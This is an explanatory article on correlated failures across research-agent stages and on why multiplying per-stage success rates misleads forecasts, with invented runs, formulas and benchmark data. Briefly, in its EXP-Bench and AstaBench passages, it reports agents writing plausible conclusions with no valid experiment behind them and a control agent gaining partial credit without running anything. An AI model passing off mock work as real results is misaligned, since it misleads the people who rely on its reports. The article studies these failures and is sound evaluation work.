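# Correlated failures across research stages and the independence assumption

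## Research stages, their success rates and the multiplication rule

A research agent is an AI system that carries out a research task with little human help. Today it is usually a language model that can read files and run code. People who build these agents or forecast their abilities often know how well an agent performs each part of research and want to know how often it will get a whole project right. The common shortcut is to multiply the success rates of the parts. By this method, an agent that designs experiments correctly 70% of the time and codes them correctly 70% of the time should do both correctly 49% of the time.

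Multiplying the stages' success rates gives the overall success rate if the stages fail independently, so that a bad design doesn't change the chance of bad code, but failures are often correlated. An agent that has misunderstood the research question will probably design the wrong experiment, write the wrong code and draw the wrong conclusion. Failures then cluster in the same attempts, and the product can be far from the true success rate.

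### One experiment, four stages

One example is a small machine-learning experiment that tests whether label smoothing makes an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, more accurate when a fifth of its training labels are wrong. Label smoothing is a training method that sets the target for the labelled category slightly below full certainty, which might make a wrong label less harmful. Accuracy is measured on test pictures with correct labels.

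A stage is one separately scored part of a research task, and this experiment has four. In the design stage, the agent decides what to vary and what to hold fixed. A sound design trains the same classifier with and without smoothing on the same faulty labels, repeats this from several random starting points, and compares accuracy on the correctly labelled test pictures. In the implementation stage, the agent writes the code to do this. In the execution stage, it runs the code, and it passes if the code finishes and produces the output it should. In the conclusion stage, the agent answers the question from the numbers, which includes noticing when the difference is no bigger than the scatter between repeats.

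Kon, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this four-way division in *EXP-Bench*, a set of 461 test tasks drawn from 51 published AI papers. Each task gives the agent a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. A language model judge compares the agent's design, code and conclusion with a reference solution, and a separate program runs the code in a clean environment. Since every stage has its own score, an agent can pass a late stage after failing an early one. Kon and colleagues warn that incorrect or mock code may still execute, and that agents can write plausible conclusions with no valid experiment behind them.

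A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, and the arithmetic below treats each stage of a run as either passed or failed. Many benchmarks publish partial scores, which are not pass rates. The design score in EXP-Bench, for example, is the share of design criteria that the agent met. An average of 0.70 could mean that 70% of runs met every criterion and the rest met none, or that every run met 70% of the criteria and none passed.

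### Four success rates

The isolated rate is how often an agent passes a stage when given it as a separate task with correct inputs. For implementation, a tester gives the agent a sound written design and scores only the code. The in-pipeline rate is how often the agent passes the stage across all full runs, including those where it had already failed an earlier stage. The conditional rate is how often it passes the stage in the runs where it passed all earlier stages. The end-to-end rate is the share of runs in which it passes every stage.

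Ten invented runs at the label-smoothing experiment show how far these can drift apart.

| Run | Design | Implementation | Execution | Conclusion | Every stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass | yes |
| 2 | pass | pass | pass | pass | yes |
| 3 | pass | pass | pass | pass | yes |
| 4 | pass | pass | pass | pass | yes |
| 5 | pass | pass | pass | fail | no |
| 6 | pass | pass | fail | fail | no |
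| 7 | pass | fail | pass | fail | no |
| 8 | fail | fail | pass | pass | no |
| 9 | fail | fail | fail | fail | no |
| 10 | fail | fail | fail | fail | no |

In run 5 the agent did everything right until it mistook random scatter for an effect. In run 8 the design and the code were both wrong, but the code ran and the agent happened to state the right answer. Suppose a tester also gave the agent each stage as a separate task, ten times per stage, and the agent passed design and implementation eight times each and execution and conclusion nine times each.

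| Rate | Design | Implementation | Execution | Conclusion | Product of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| In-pipeline | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Conditional | 7/10 = 0.70 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.40 |

The agent passed every stage in four runs out of ten, so the end-to-end rate is 0.40. The isolated rates overshoot it and the in-pipeline rates fall far short. (Design has the same conditional and in-pipeline rate because no stage comes before it.)

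### The chain rule and what independence adds

The conditional rates were bound to give the right answer. Write D, I, E and C for passing design, implementation, execution and conclusion, and read P(I | D) as the probability of passing implementation given a pass in design. The chain rule of probability is then

$$P(D, I, E, C) = P(D) \cdot P(I \mid D) \cdot P(E \mid D, I) \cdot P(C \mid D, I, E)$$

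In the ten runs this is 7/10 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving 4/10. The cancellation requires no assumption about why runs fail or whether their failures are related. If no run survives to some stage, that stage has no conditional rate, but the end-to-end rate is zero anyway. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, use the same fact to prove a guarantee for step-by-step problem solving. If every correct partial solution leads to a correct next step with probability at least 0.90, ten steps succeed with probability at least about 0.35, whether or not the steps are independent.

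Conditional rates come only from full runs with every stage scored. Anyone who has those runs can count the end-to-end successes directly, so a prediction has to start from something other than conditional rates.

Independence means that the chance of passing a stage is the same whatever happened at the other stages. If it holds, P(I | D) equals P(I), the later terms simplify in the same way, and in-pipeline rates can replace conditional ones. It does not hold in the invented runs, where the agent passed implementation in six of the seven runs with a sound design and in none of the three with a bad one. The in-pipeline rate of 0.60 averages over both groups. *Odds Law* (2026) states the product as a lemma, the "serial law", for chains that are correct only when every stage is. The same lemma shows how much the product depends on independence, since without it four stages at 0.70 are compatible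 with any end-to-end rate from 0 to 0.70.

Real research tasks give reasons to doubt that stages fail independently. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) describes how, when an agent cannot load a model that its experiment requires, the evaluation metrics, statistical comparisons and ablation studies (repeats of the experiment with one component removed) can all score zero. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) proposes that an ideal reasoning model's accuracies on two independent questions multiply, so that 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.56. "Independent" there describes the questions, and an actual agent could still fail two unrelated questions together, for instance because it ran short of time on both.

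Using isolated rates requires a further assumption, that a stage is equally hard inside a full run and on its own. When Liu and colleagues multiply success rates for pairs of problems, they separately require that the standalone rates match the rates inside the combined task and that outcomes within a run be independent. Together these conditions make each isolated rate equal to the matching conditional rate. The multiplication requires only that equality, which can hold under some kinds of dependence. If later stages fail only because they receive wrong results from earlier ones, isolated rates still multiply correctly, because isolated tests supply correct inputs and conditional rates include only runs where the inputs were correct.

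The equality fails when the setting changes the difficulty. In EXP-Bench the agent had 40 minutes for the whole task, so time spent on the design left less for the code. The setting can also make a problem easier. Liu and colleagues gave four DeepSeek models pairs of mathematics problems in which the second problem did not depend on the first. Average success on the second problem was 36.2% when the prompt included nothing about the first, 57.2% when it included the first problem's answer, and 58.3% when it also included the reasoning. The prompts also differed in their instructions, so the answer itself may not have caused the improvement. Still, the score on a problem presented alone was a poor guide to the score on the same problem presented after another.

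With both assumptions granted, the arithmetic is quick. Four stages at 0.70 give

$$0.70^4 = 0.24$$

and ten give 0.70¹⁰ = 0.03. The ten-step version appears in Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025), in *AstaBench*, a suite of tests for research agents from the Allen Institute for AI. The best agents there completed about 70% of the steps in end-to-end research tasks, with roughly ten steps to an experiment, and the paper uses the calculation to explain why they almost never completed all of them. The highest completion rate it observed was 5%. Each of the two end-to-end test sets has 40 tasks, so 5% is two tasks and 3% is about one. Agreement at that level is weak evidence for independence.

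If ten success rates average 0.70, their product is largest, at about 0.03, when they are all equal. Five rates of 0.90 and five of 0.50 have the same average, but their product is 0.018.

### From missiles to language models

The rule is much older than language models. According to the US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998), the German team behind the V-1 missile developed what was probably the first reliability model during the Second World War. It rested on a theory of Eric Pieruschka's: if one element survives with probability 1/x, a set of n identical elements survives with probability (1/x)ⁿ. Engineers sometimes call the result Lusser's law, after the reliability pioneer Robert Lusser, and more often the formula for a series system, meaning a system that works only if every part works:

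$$R_s = R_1 \times R_2 \times \dots \times R_n$$

Engineers attach conditions to the multiplication rule. The US standards institute NIST, in *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, requires that parts fail independently and that the first failure bring the whole system down. It also limits these models to parts that nobody repairs. A research agent can read an error message and fix its code, so a failed attempt inside a stage need not be final.

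The formula entered the argument about language models through Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at Meta and New York University. He spoke on 24 March 2023 at a debate on the question in the title of NYU's *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* and used the argument in his position statement. Most language models are autoregressive: they produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each conditioned on the text so far. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

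$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. With an error rate of 1% per token, 100 tokens come out right about 37% of the time. The slide, as PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes it, carried the proviso "assuming independence of errors". Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recalls that LeCun himself described this as a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The proviso tends to drop out when people repeat the formula.

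Critics first disputed the idea that an error is final. In the discussion under *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that a model thinking aloud can notice and correct a wrong answer it has written, so the probability of error can fall as the text grows. A defender of LeCun replied that if a model's next-token probabilities differ at all from those of human writing, its long outputs become exponentially less probable, as human writing, than typical human texts are. The response was that a model only needs to continue sensibly, not reproduce a particular text. That seems right for research too, where many different programs implement the same experiment correctly.

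Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack independence and the uniform error rate together. They argue that a small share of "key" tokens, perhaps 5 to 10%, carries most of the risk, and that an error on one of these pulls the following text along with it, so errors cluster. Their replacement formula has k key tokens with a high error rate and n − k others with a low one:

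$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k \, (1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

This is still a product, and unequal error rates alone do not slow its decline. Nine key tokens with a 5% error rate and 91 others at 0.1% give a success probability of 0.575, compared with 0.581 if all 100 tokens had the average error rate. The gentler decline depends on the hypothesis that k grows more slowly than n. Arbuzov and colleagues admit that nobody has yet measured the three quantities together on one benchmark.

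They also trace an older concern, from 2015, that small errors compound because a model trained on correct text must, in use, continue from its own flawed output. The (1 − e)ⁿ formula leaves out this dependence, in which one error makes the next more likely. Miranda (2026) argues in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is correct and that whether trained systems make independent errors they cannot recover from is an empirical question. This is probably the right way to frame the dispute. The same question applies to four research stages instead of thousands of tokens, and to Toby Ord's half-life model, which assumes a constant failure rate over the length of a task.

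### Why forecasters need to know

If a forecaster multiplies the stage success rates, raising every stage from 0.70 to 0.90 increases the predicted end-to-end rate from 0.24 to 0.66 for four stages and from 0.03 to 0.35 for ten. To succeed half the time under this rule, an agent would need a rate of 0.84 at each of four stages or 0.93 at each of ten. An agent that always passed or failed all its stages together would need only 0.50. Two forecasters who agree on every stage score can therefore disagree by years about when agents will do research unaided, only because they make different assumptions about independence.

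People who multiply stage success rates may also be combining different kinds of rates without noticing. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey, points out that a test suite can mix isolated tasks with connected sequences, so a reader has to know what an agent started with and what counted as success before comparing overall scores. AstaBench contains both. Its SUPER-Expert tasks test whether an agent can set up and run experiments from published papers, and its DiscoveryBench tasks test whether an agent can find and verify hypotheses in a given dataset. Multiplying those two scores gives, at best, a product of isolated rates measured on different tasks. The step scores in AstaBench's end-to-end tasks come from full runs and behave like in-pipeline rates. These scores also need careful interpretation because, according to the survey, a control agent called Faker earns partial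 credit for steps even though it never executes an experiment and completes no task.

The errors can offset each other. Using success rates from isolated stages makes the forecast too high if stages are harder inside a full run, while multiplying the rates makes it too low if failures cluster. If an agent has both problems, its actual success rate could be close to the forecast, which would lead the forecaster to trust two false assumptions.

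## How correlation changes the predicted end-to-end rate

Elementary probability gives the exact error that correlation causes in a product of in-pipeline rates. For two stages, the error depends only on the stage rates and the correlation between the stages. For three or more, it also depends on how all the stages succeed or fail together, so two agents with the same stage rates and the same correlation between every pair of stages can still complete different shares of their runs.

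### Two stages

Score each stage of a run 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and write h₁ and h₂ for the scores at two stages. Their averages over many runs are the in-pipeline rates p₁ and p₂. The product h₁h₂ equals 1 only if the run passes both stages, so its average is the end-to-end rate. The covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here means

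$$\text{Cov}(h_1, h_2) = P(\text{both pass}) - p_1 p_2$$

and therefore

$$P(\text{both pass}) = p_1 p_2 + \text{Cov}(h_1, h_2)$$

The covariance is zero if the stages are independent. It is positive if the stages pass together and fail together more often than independence implies, which is called positive dependence. It is negative if passing one stage makes failing the other more likely.

Since p₁ and p₂ stay fixed, the same covariance also determines the other outcomes:

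$$P(\text{both fail}) = (1-p_1)(1-p_2) + \text{Cov}(h_1, h_2)$$

$$P(\text{only stage 1 passes}) = p_1(1-p_2) - \text{Cov}(h_1, h_2)$$

Positive dependence makes mixed results rarer and both clean passes and complete failures more common. In the ten invented label-smoothing runs, the agent passed design seven times and implementation six times. Under independence, 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of runs would pass both stages. The agent passed both in six runs, so the covariance is 0.60 − 0.42 = 0.18. Under independence, 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of runs would fail both stages. Adding the covariance gives 0.30, which matches the three runs with a bad design and bad code.

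Large covariances also occur in real agent systems. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), one language-model agent handed its work to another on retail and finance tasks. A program checked whether each agent had followed a set of rules, and the system succeeded only if both had. The first agent always ran the same mid-sized Mistral model, while the second ran one of three models, with 6,000 tasks for each. The products below are calculated from the published counts.

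| Model behind the second agent | First agent passes | Second agent passes | Both pass, if independent | Both pass, observed | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Smaller, from the same company | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| From another company | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

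With the same model in both positions, multiplying the two success rates predicts success on 38% of tasks, but the system succeeded on 60%. These were not research tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues also expect positive dependence in other kinds of work, but make no claim about its size there.

The effect of this clustering depends on the second agent's role. If both agents have to pass, a run that fails twice is no worse than one that fails once, so more runs succeed when the failures fall in the same runs. If the second agent is there to catch the first one's mistakes, clustering is harmful because it makes double failures more common. In the same-model condition, they happened more than twice as often as independence implies. Bhardwaj and colleagues are mostly concerned with such backups, and they warn that assuming independence makes operators overconfident. For a research task in which every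 stage has to be right, the same assumption makes the predicted end-to-end success rate too low.

### More than two stages

The two-stage identity extends to any number of stages by treating "passes everything after stage 1" as a single second stage. The end-to-end rate is then p₁ times the probability of passing all the later stages, plus the covariance between stage 1 and that joint pass. The probability of passing all the later stages splits in the same way, and so on down to the last pair. For m stages the result, which Bhardwaj and colleagues prove, is

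$$P(\text{all pass}) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i + \sum_{k=1}^{m-1} \left(\prod_{i<k} p_i\right) \text{Cov}\left(h_k, \prod_{i>k} h_i\right)$$

where the empty product, for k = 1, equals 1.

In the ten invented runs, the in-pipeline rates of 0.70, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.50 multiply to 0.147, and the end-to-end rate was 0.40. The formula divides the missing 0.253 into three parts:

- Design with a joint pass in the three later stages has covariance 0.40 − 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.12.
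- Implementation with a joint pass in execution and conclusion has covariance 0.40 − 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.10, which the formula multiplies by 0.70 to give 0.07.
- Execution with conclusion has covariance 0.50 − 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.15, which the formula multiplies by 0.70 × 0.60 to give 0.063.

Listing the stages in a different order changes the parts but not their total. The parts describe the gap but don't show which stage caused it.

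Each covariance in the formula is between passing one stage and passing all the later ones, so the end-to-end rate can fall below the product of the stage rates even when every pair of stages is positively correlated. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs at a three-stage task. It passes all three stages in 14 runs, fails all three in 17, and fails exactly one in the other 69, with each stage failing alone 23 times. Every stage then has a pass rate of 0.60. Each pair of stages passes together in 37 runs, slightly more than the 36 that independence implies, so all the pairwise correlations are positive. The end-to-end rate is 0.14, well below the product of 0.216.

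Bhardwaj and colleagues say that for a system in which every part has to work, the product is conservative and dependence can only help. Their argument that dependence helps covers two components, and the 100 runs show that positive pairwise correlation does not guarantee this for three. A stronger condition, association, does. Random variables are associated if any two nondecreasing functions of them have a covariance of zero or more. Huseby and Dahl, in *STK3405*, lecture notes for a reliability course at the University of Oslo, show that for associated components the average of the product is at least the product of the averages. The proof removes one component at a time, as in the formula above, and association ensures that no term is negative.

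Stages are associated if they pass or fail independently given some underlying condition of the run, such as how well the agent understood the task, and if a better condition never lowers the chance of passing any stage. This plausibly describes many research failures, and both models worked out below have this form. It leaves out competition between stages for limited time.

### Limits that hold under any dependence

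Without any information about dependence, the stage rates still confine the end-to-end rate to a range:

$$\max\left(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i - (m-1)\right) \le P(\text{all pass}) \le \min_i p_i$$

Statisticians call these the Fréchet–Hoeffding limits. The upper limit holds because every run that passes all the stages must pass the hardest one. An agent reaches it if its failures are nested, meaning that any run that fails an easier stage also fails all the harder ones.

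Stage i fails in a fraction 1 − pᵢ of the runs. The end-to-end rate is lowest when these failures are spread over as many runs as possible. If no two fall in the same run, the share of spoiled runs is the sum of the failure rates. For four stages at 0.70, that sum is 1.20, or twelve stage failures in ten runs. This is enough to put at least one failure in every run, so the end-to-end rate can be as low as zero, and its upper limit is 0.70.

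| Rate at each of four stages | Lower limit | Product | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

Bhardwaj and colleagues note that the lower limit on the end-to-end rate is zero whenever the average rate across m stages is at most 1 − 1/m. That threshold is 0.75 for four stages and 0.90 for ten, so for most agents that have trouble with research, the stage rates alone can't rule out an end-to-end rate of zero. Records of which pairs and triples of stages passed together can narrow the range of possible end-to-end rates.

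When stage pass rates are high, their product is just above the lowest possible end-to-end rate. Independent failures that are rare seldom occur in the same run, so they already spoil nearly as many runs as they can. For an agent that passes each of four stages 95% of the time, dependence could put the end-to-end rate little more than one percentage point below the product, but almost 14 points above it. The product of in-pipeline rates is therefore close to a worst case for a strong agent, but only a rough estimate for a weak one, in the middle of a wide range of possible end-to-end rates.

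### A shared cause

The simplest model of correlated failure has one cause that ruins the whole run. With probability c, something goes wrong that makes the agent fail every stage, such as a misreading of the research question. In all other runs the stages pass independently, each with probability q. Each stage then has an in-pipeline rate of (1 − c)q, and the end-to-end rate for four stages is

$$P(\text{all pass}) = (1-c)\,q^4$$

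Holding the in-pipeline rate at 0.70 while c varies isolates the effect of correlation. Then q = 0.70/(1 − c), and the end-to-end rate is 0.70⁴/(1 − c)³. The table includes the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two pass/fail variables, which is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Phi is 0 for independent stages and 1 for equally hard stages that always pass or fail together.

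| c | q | Share of a stage's failures due to the shared cause | Phi for any two stages | End-to-end rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.875 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |

The value of c cannot exceed 0.30, because at that point the shared cause accounts for every failure. At c = 0.1, a misunderstanding in one run out of ten makes the true end-to-end rate more than a third higher than the product prediction.

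Misunderstandings lower an agent's end-to-end rate, even though the correlation they cause makes the product of its stage rates an underestimate. The table compares agents with the same stage rates, so an agent that loses a tenth of its runs to a shared cause has to be better in the other nine tenths to reach 0.70. If a shared cause also made a tenth of runs fail for an agent that passes each stage independently at 0.70, its end-to-end rate would fall from 0.24 to 0.9 × 0.24 = 0.22. Removing the misunderstandings from the agent in the c = 0.1 row would remove the correlation and raise its end-to-end rate from 0.33 to 0.78⁴, or 0.37.

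Reliability engineers have used a model of this kind since 1975, when K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, present it for groups of identical components. Each component has a failure rate λ, measured in failures per unit of time, which splits into an independent part and a part due to common causes:

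$$\lambda = \lambda^{(i)} + \lambda^{(c)}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\lambda^{(c)}}{\lambda}$$

The beta factor is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause, which in this model always disables every component in the group. For a research run with equal stage rates p, the corresponding quantity is c/(1 − p), shown in the third column of the table.

Engineers mostly apply the model to backups, where a small beta matters a great deal. Take two identical components, only one of which has to work. Rausand and Lundteigen give the average probability of finding both broken when needed as approximately

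$$\frac{[(1-\beta)\lambda\tau]^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda\tau}{2}$$

where τ is the time between inspections. If λτ is 0.01, this is about 0.00003 with no common causes and 0.0005 with a beta of 0.10, an increase of about sixteen times. If both components have to work, the same beta of 0.10 helps. Each component fails alone at a rate of 0.9λ and both fail together at a rate of 0.1λ, so the system fails at a rate of 1.9λ instead of 2λ, a reduction of 5%.

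The beta factor for equipment is usually small. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) gives typical values of 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment, and higher values for components that share their environment, design or maintenance. If a research agent with stage rates of 0.70 had a beta of 0.10, c would be 0.03 and the end-to-end rate would be 0.26, so the product rule's prediction of 0.24 would be close enough.

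The stages of a research run usually share a model, a set of instructions and a record of earlier work, so there is little reason to expect values that low. Fitting the shared-cause model to the two-agent tasks with the same model in both positions gives c = 1 − 0.38/0.60, or about 0.36, which would mean that shared causes account for 92% of the first agent's failures. This probably overestimates common causes, because some of the second agent's failures may have happened when it received bad work from the first, and some tasks were presumably hard for both. Engineers count failures passed from one stage to the next separately, as cascading failures, and a 1980 definition by Smith and Watson, quoted by Rausand and Lundteigen, excludes them from common-cause failures. Two pass rates and a count of joint passes are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

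### Runs of varying quality

Many weaknesses damage a run without ruining it. An agent might only roughly understand the question, or choose a workable but awkward approach that makes every later stage somewhat harder. A model can represent this by giving each run its own quality Q between 0 and 1 and letting every stage of that run pass independently with probability Q. The stage rate is then the average of Q across runs, and the end-to-end rate for four stages is the average of Q⁴.

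Suppose Q follows a Beta(2, 0.857) distribution. The Beta distribution is a standard family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 and has no connection with the beta factor. With these parameters most runs are good and a long tail of them is poor. For a Beta(a, b) distribution, the average and the phi coefficient between any two stages are

$$\frac{a}{a+b} = 0.70, \qquad \phi = \frac{1}{a+b+1} = 0.26$$

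Both agree with the shared-cause model at c = 0.1. Anyone who compared the agents on their stage rates and pairwise correlations would find no difference between them. The end-to-end rate is

$$E[Q^4] = \frac{a}{a+b} \cdot \frac{a+1}{a+b+1} \cdot \frac{a+2}{a+b+2} \cdot \frac{a+3}{a+b+3} = 0.38$$

compared with 0.33 for the shared cause and 0.24 under independence.

| Stages passed out of four | Independent | Shared cause, c = 0.1 | Varying quality |
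|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 6% |
| 1 | 8% | 3% | 12% |
| 2 | 26% | 16% | 18% |
| 3 | 41% | 38% | 26% |
| 4 | 24% | 33% | 38% |

The difference comes from the conditional rates, which are the four fractions in the formula and equal 0.70, 0.78, 0.82 and 0.85. These rates keep rising because each pass is further evidence that the run is a good one. In the shared-cause model the conditional rates are 0.70, 0.78, 0.78 and 0.78, because a single pass proves that the shared cause is absent and later passes add no information.

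The models' predictions differ more as tasks get longer. For ten stages, each with a success rate of 0.70, multiplying the rates gives 0.03. The shared-cause model gives 0.07 and the varying-quality model gives 0.21, although both still have a phi of 0.26 between every pair of stages. A forecaster who had measured the stage rates and pairwise correlations perfectly could therefore be wrong by a factor of three about how often the agent completes the task.

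Bhardwaj and colleagues reach the same conclusion with three components. Each component passes 60% of the time, and each pair passes together 46.5% of the time. If a single normally distributed factor drives the correlation, all three pass in 39% of cases. They also construct an alternative with the same individual and pair pass rates, in which all three pass in only 33% of cases and no case passes exactly one component.

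Equipment models show how large such differences can become. Lagos and Ávila set six models of simultaneous failure to the same pairwise beta factor, the share of a component's failures that also disable a given other component. They calculated how many of 30 working components fail, on average, in the first failure event. Across the models, this average ranged from 1.05 to 1.91 with a pairwise beta of 5%, and from 1.94 to 15 with a pairwise beta of 50%. The smallest values came from a model in which components either fail alone or all fail at once, and the largest from one in which each shock gives every component the same independent chance of failing.

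Pooling the results of strong and weak agents makes Q vary even if each agent's own stages fail independently, so the variation need not come from anything that happens during a run. Q is a convenient summary of the dependence, but it doesn't identify what made a run good or bad. A Beta curve is only one of many shapes its distribution might have.

### Splitting the gap between prediction and result

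All the calculations so far start from in-pipeline rates. Forecasters more often have isolated rates. An end-to-end rate below the product of isolated rates may look like evidence against positive dependence, which should push it up. To see whether it is, divide the comparison in two:

$$\frac{\text{observed}}{\text{isolated product}} = \frac{\text{observed}}{\text{in-pipeline product}} \times \frac{\text{in-pipeline product}}{\text{isolated product}}$$

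The dependence factor is the observed rate divided by the in-pipeline product. It is above 1 if runs pass every stage more often than independence implies. The setting factor is the in-pipeline product divided by the isolated product. It is below 1 if the agent does worse at the stages inside full runs than in separate tests.

Suppose an agent passes each of four stages 90% of the time in isolation and 70% of the time in full runs, and completes 35% of full runs. Multiplying the four isolated pass rates gives 65.6%, and multiplying the four full-run pass rates gives 24.0%.

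| Ratio | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence factor | 0.35 / 0.240 | 1.46 |
| Setting factor | 0.240 / 0.656 | 0.37 |
| Observed over isolated product | 0.35 / 0.656 | 0.53 |

The agent's failures cluster enough to raise its end-to-end rate by 46%, but it still completes about half as many runs as its isolated rates predict.

In the ten invented runs, the dependence factor is 0.40/0.147 = 2.72 and the setting factor is 0.147/0.52 = 0.28, which together give 0.40/0.52 = 0.77. The forecast from isolated rates was about 30% higher than the true rate, even though the dependence in this dataset is very strong.

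A setting factor below 1 can mean that a stage is harder in a full run, or that it fails more often because an earlier stage passed on a wrong result. For example, suppose design and implementation each have an isolated rate of 0.80, a bad design always leads to bad code, and a good design leaves implementation exactly as hard as in the separate test. The in-pipeline rate for implementation is then 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, and so is the end-to-end rate. The dependence factor is 0.64/(0.80 × 0.64) = 1.25, and the setting factor is (0.80 × 0.64)/0.64 = 0.80. The two factors cancel, so the product of the isolated rates correctly predicts the end-to-end rate, even though the setting factor is below 1 and implementation is no harder in the full run when the design is good.

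The dependence factor is also a poor measure of how strongly stages are linked, because its maximum depends on their pass rates. For four stages with pass rates of 0.70, the maximum is 0.70/0.24, or 2.9, and for ten it is about 25. In the two-agent tasks, the factor was 1.57 when both agents ran the same model and 1.61 when the second ran a smaller model from the same company. Yet the link was stronger with the same model, as measured by the odds ratio, which compares one agent's odds of failing when the other has failed with its odds when the other has passed. The smaller model failed more often, which lowered the product of the pass rates and left more room for the end-to-end rate to exceed it.

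The conditional rates multiply to the observed rate, so dividing each one by the matching isolated rate splits the same overall ratio by stage. In the invented runs, the ratios are 0.88 for design, 1.07 for implementation, 0.93 for execution and 0.89 for conclusion, which multiply to 0.77. In this comparison, failures carried forward from an earlier stage no longer count against the later ones. The implementation ratio is above 1, even though the in-pipeline rate of 0.60 was well below the isolated rate of 0.80. When its own design was sound, the agent wrote correct code slightly more often than in the separate test, but the difference between six passes in seven runs and eight in ten could easily be chance.

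## How one weakness can cause failures at several stages

In the ten invented label-smoothing runs, every run with a bad design also had bad code. This could have happened in several ways. The agent may have misunderstood the experiment's purpose, which damaged both stages. This would be a shared cause, meaning one weakness or event that makes failure more likely at two or more stages. Or the agent may have written code that faithfully implemented a bad design. This would be propagation, in which a failure at one stage causes a failure at a later one. In data from many tasks, some tasks may also be hard at every stage.

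Multiplying the success rates measured for each stage in isolation still gives a correct forecast when errors only propagate, as explained earlier. The forecast is too low when a misunderstanding ruins whole runs, because the product counts the misunderstanding once per stage when it happens only once per run.

### Misunderstanding the goal

Suppose the agent mistakenly thinks the label-smoothing question is whether smoothing helps a classifier find wrong labels in its training data. Its design then compares the number of wrong labels each version of the classifier finds. Its code computes the detection rate and may never load the test pictures. The program can still finish without an error, so the run passes the execution stage if the scorer only checks that the code finished, but fails if the scorer looks for accuracy figures. The conclusion addresses the wrong question even if the statistics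 are careful.

In the log, the agent would restate the task incorrectly, and all its later work would follow that restatement, with variable names, output files and the final report all referring to detection. There might be no more error messages than usual. A reviewer who compared the code only with the agent's plan would find nothing wrong.

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) found many failures that look like this. They turned 100 published papers into research tasks and gave each task to eight combinations of a language model and a harness, the software that supplies the model's tools and runs it in a loop. The agent received background and an unresolved problem, then worked through ideation, literature retrieval, execution, analysis, writing and a review of its own report. A judge agent running Claude Opus 5 read the logs, code, data and report from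 each of the 800 runs and matched the faults it found to a list of 45 failure patterns. In 68.1% of runs the agent had chosen a measure that did not reflect the research objective, and in 52.5% its experiment did not test its stated hypothesis. Gradual drift away from the goal appeared in only 7.8%. Agents that pursued the wrong goal had mostly done so from the start, so the error could affect every later stage.

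One task, on small firms' adoption of digital technology, shows how hard it is to tell whether a misunderstanding comes from the model or the task description. The published study's target was a prediction error. Claude Sonnet 5 instead measured differences in adoption between firms of different sizes, and did so competently. GLM-5.2 ranked the barriers to adoption and never mentioned prediction error in its report. The two models may share a weakness, but the task description left out the paper's method and results, so a capable human might also have picked another measure.

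### Weak debugging

An agent that debugs poorly can't find why its code misbehaves, or it fixes the symptom and leaves the fault in place. Suppose a mistake in the label-smoothing code turns smoothing off in both versions of the classifier. The implementation stage fails, but the execution stage may pass because the program finishes. Both versions then reach the same accuracy whenever they have the same random starting point, and an agent that doesn't trace this to the code will conclude that smoothing has no effect. If the fault crashes the program instead, the execution stage fails too.

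Coding problems can also lower the score for the design stage, which comes before any code, because agents revise their designs. An agent that can't get ten repeats to run may settle for one, and a scorer who reads the final design will mark that design down. In a log, signs of coding problems would be an error message that returns after several edits, a change of plan straight after a crash, or identical numbers from two conditions that should differ.

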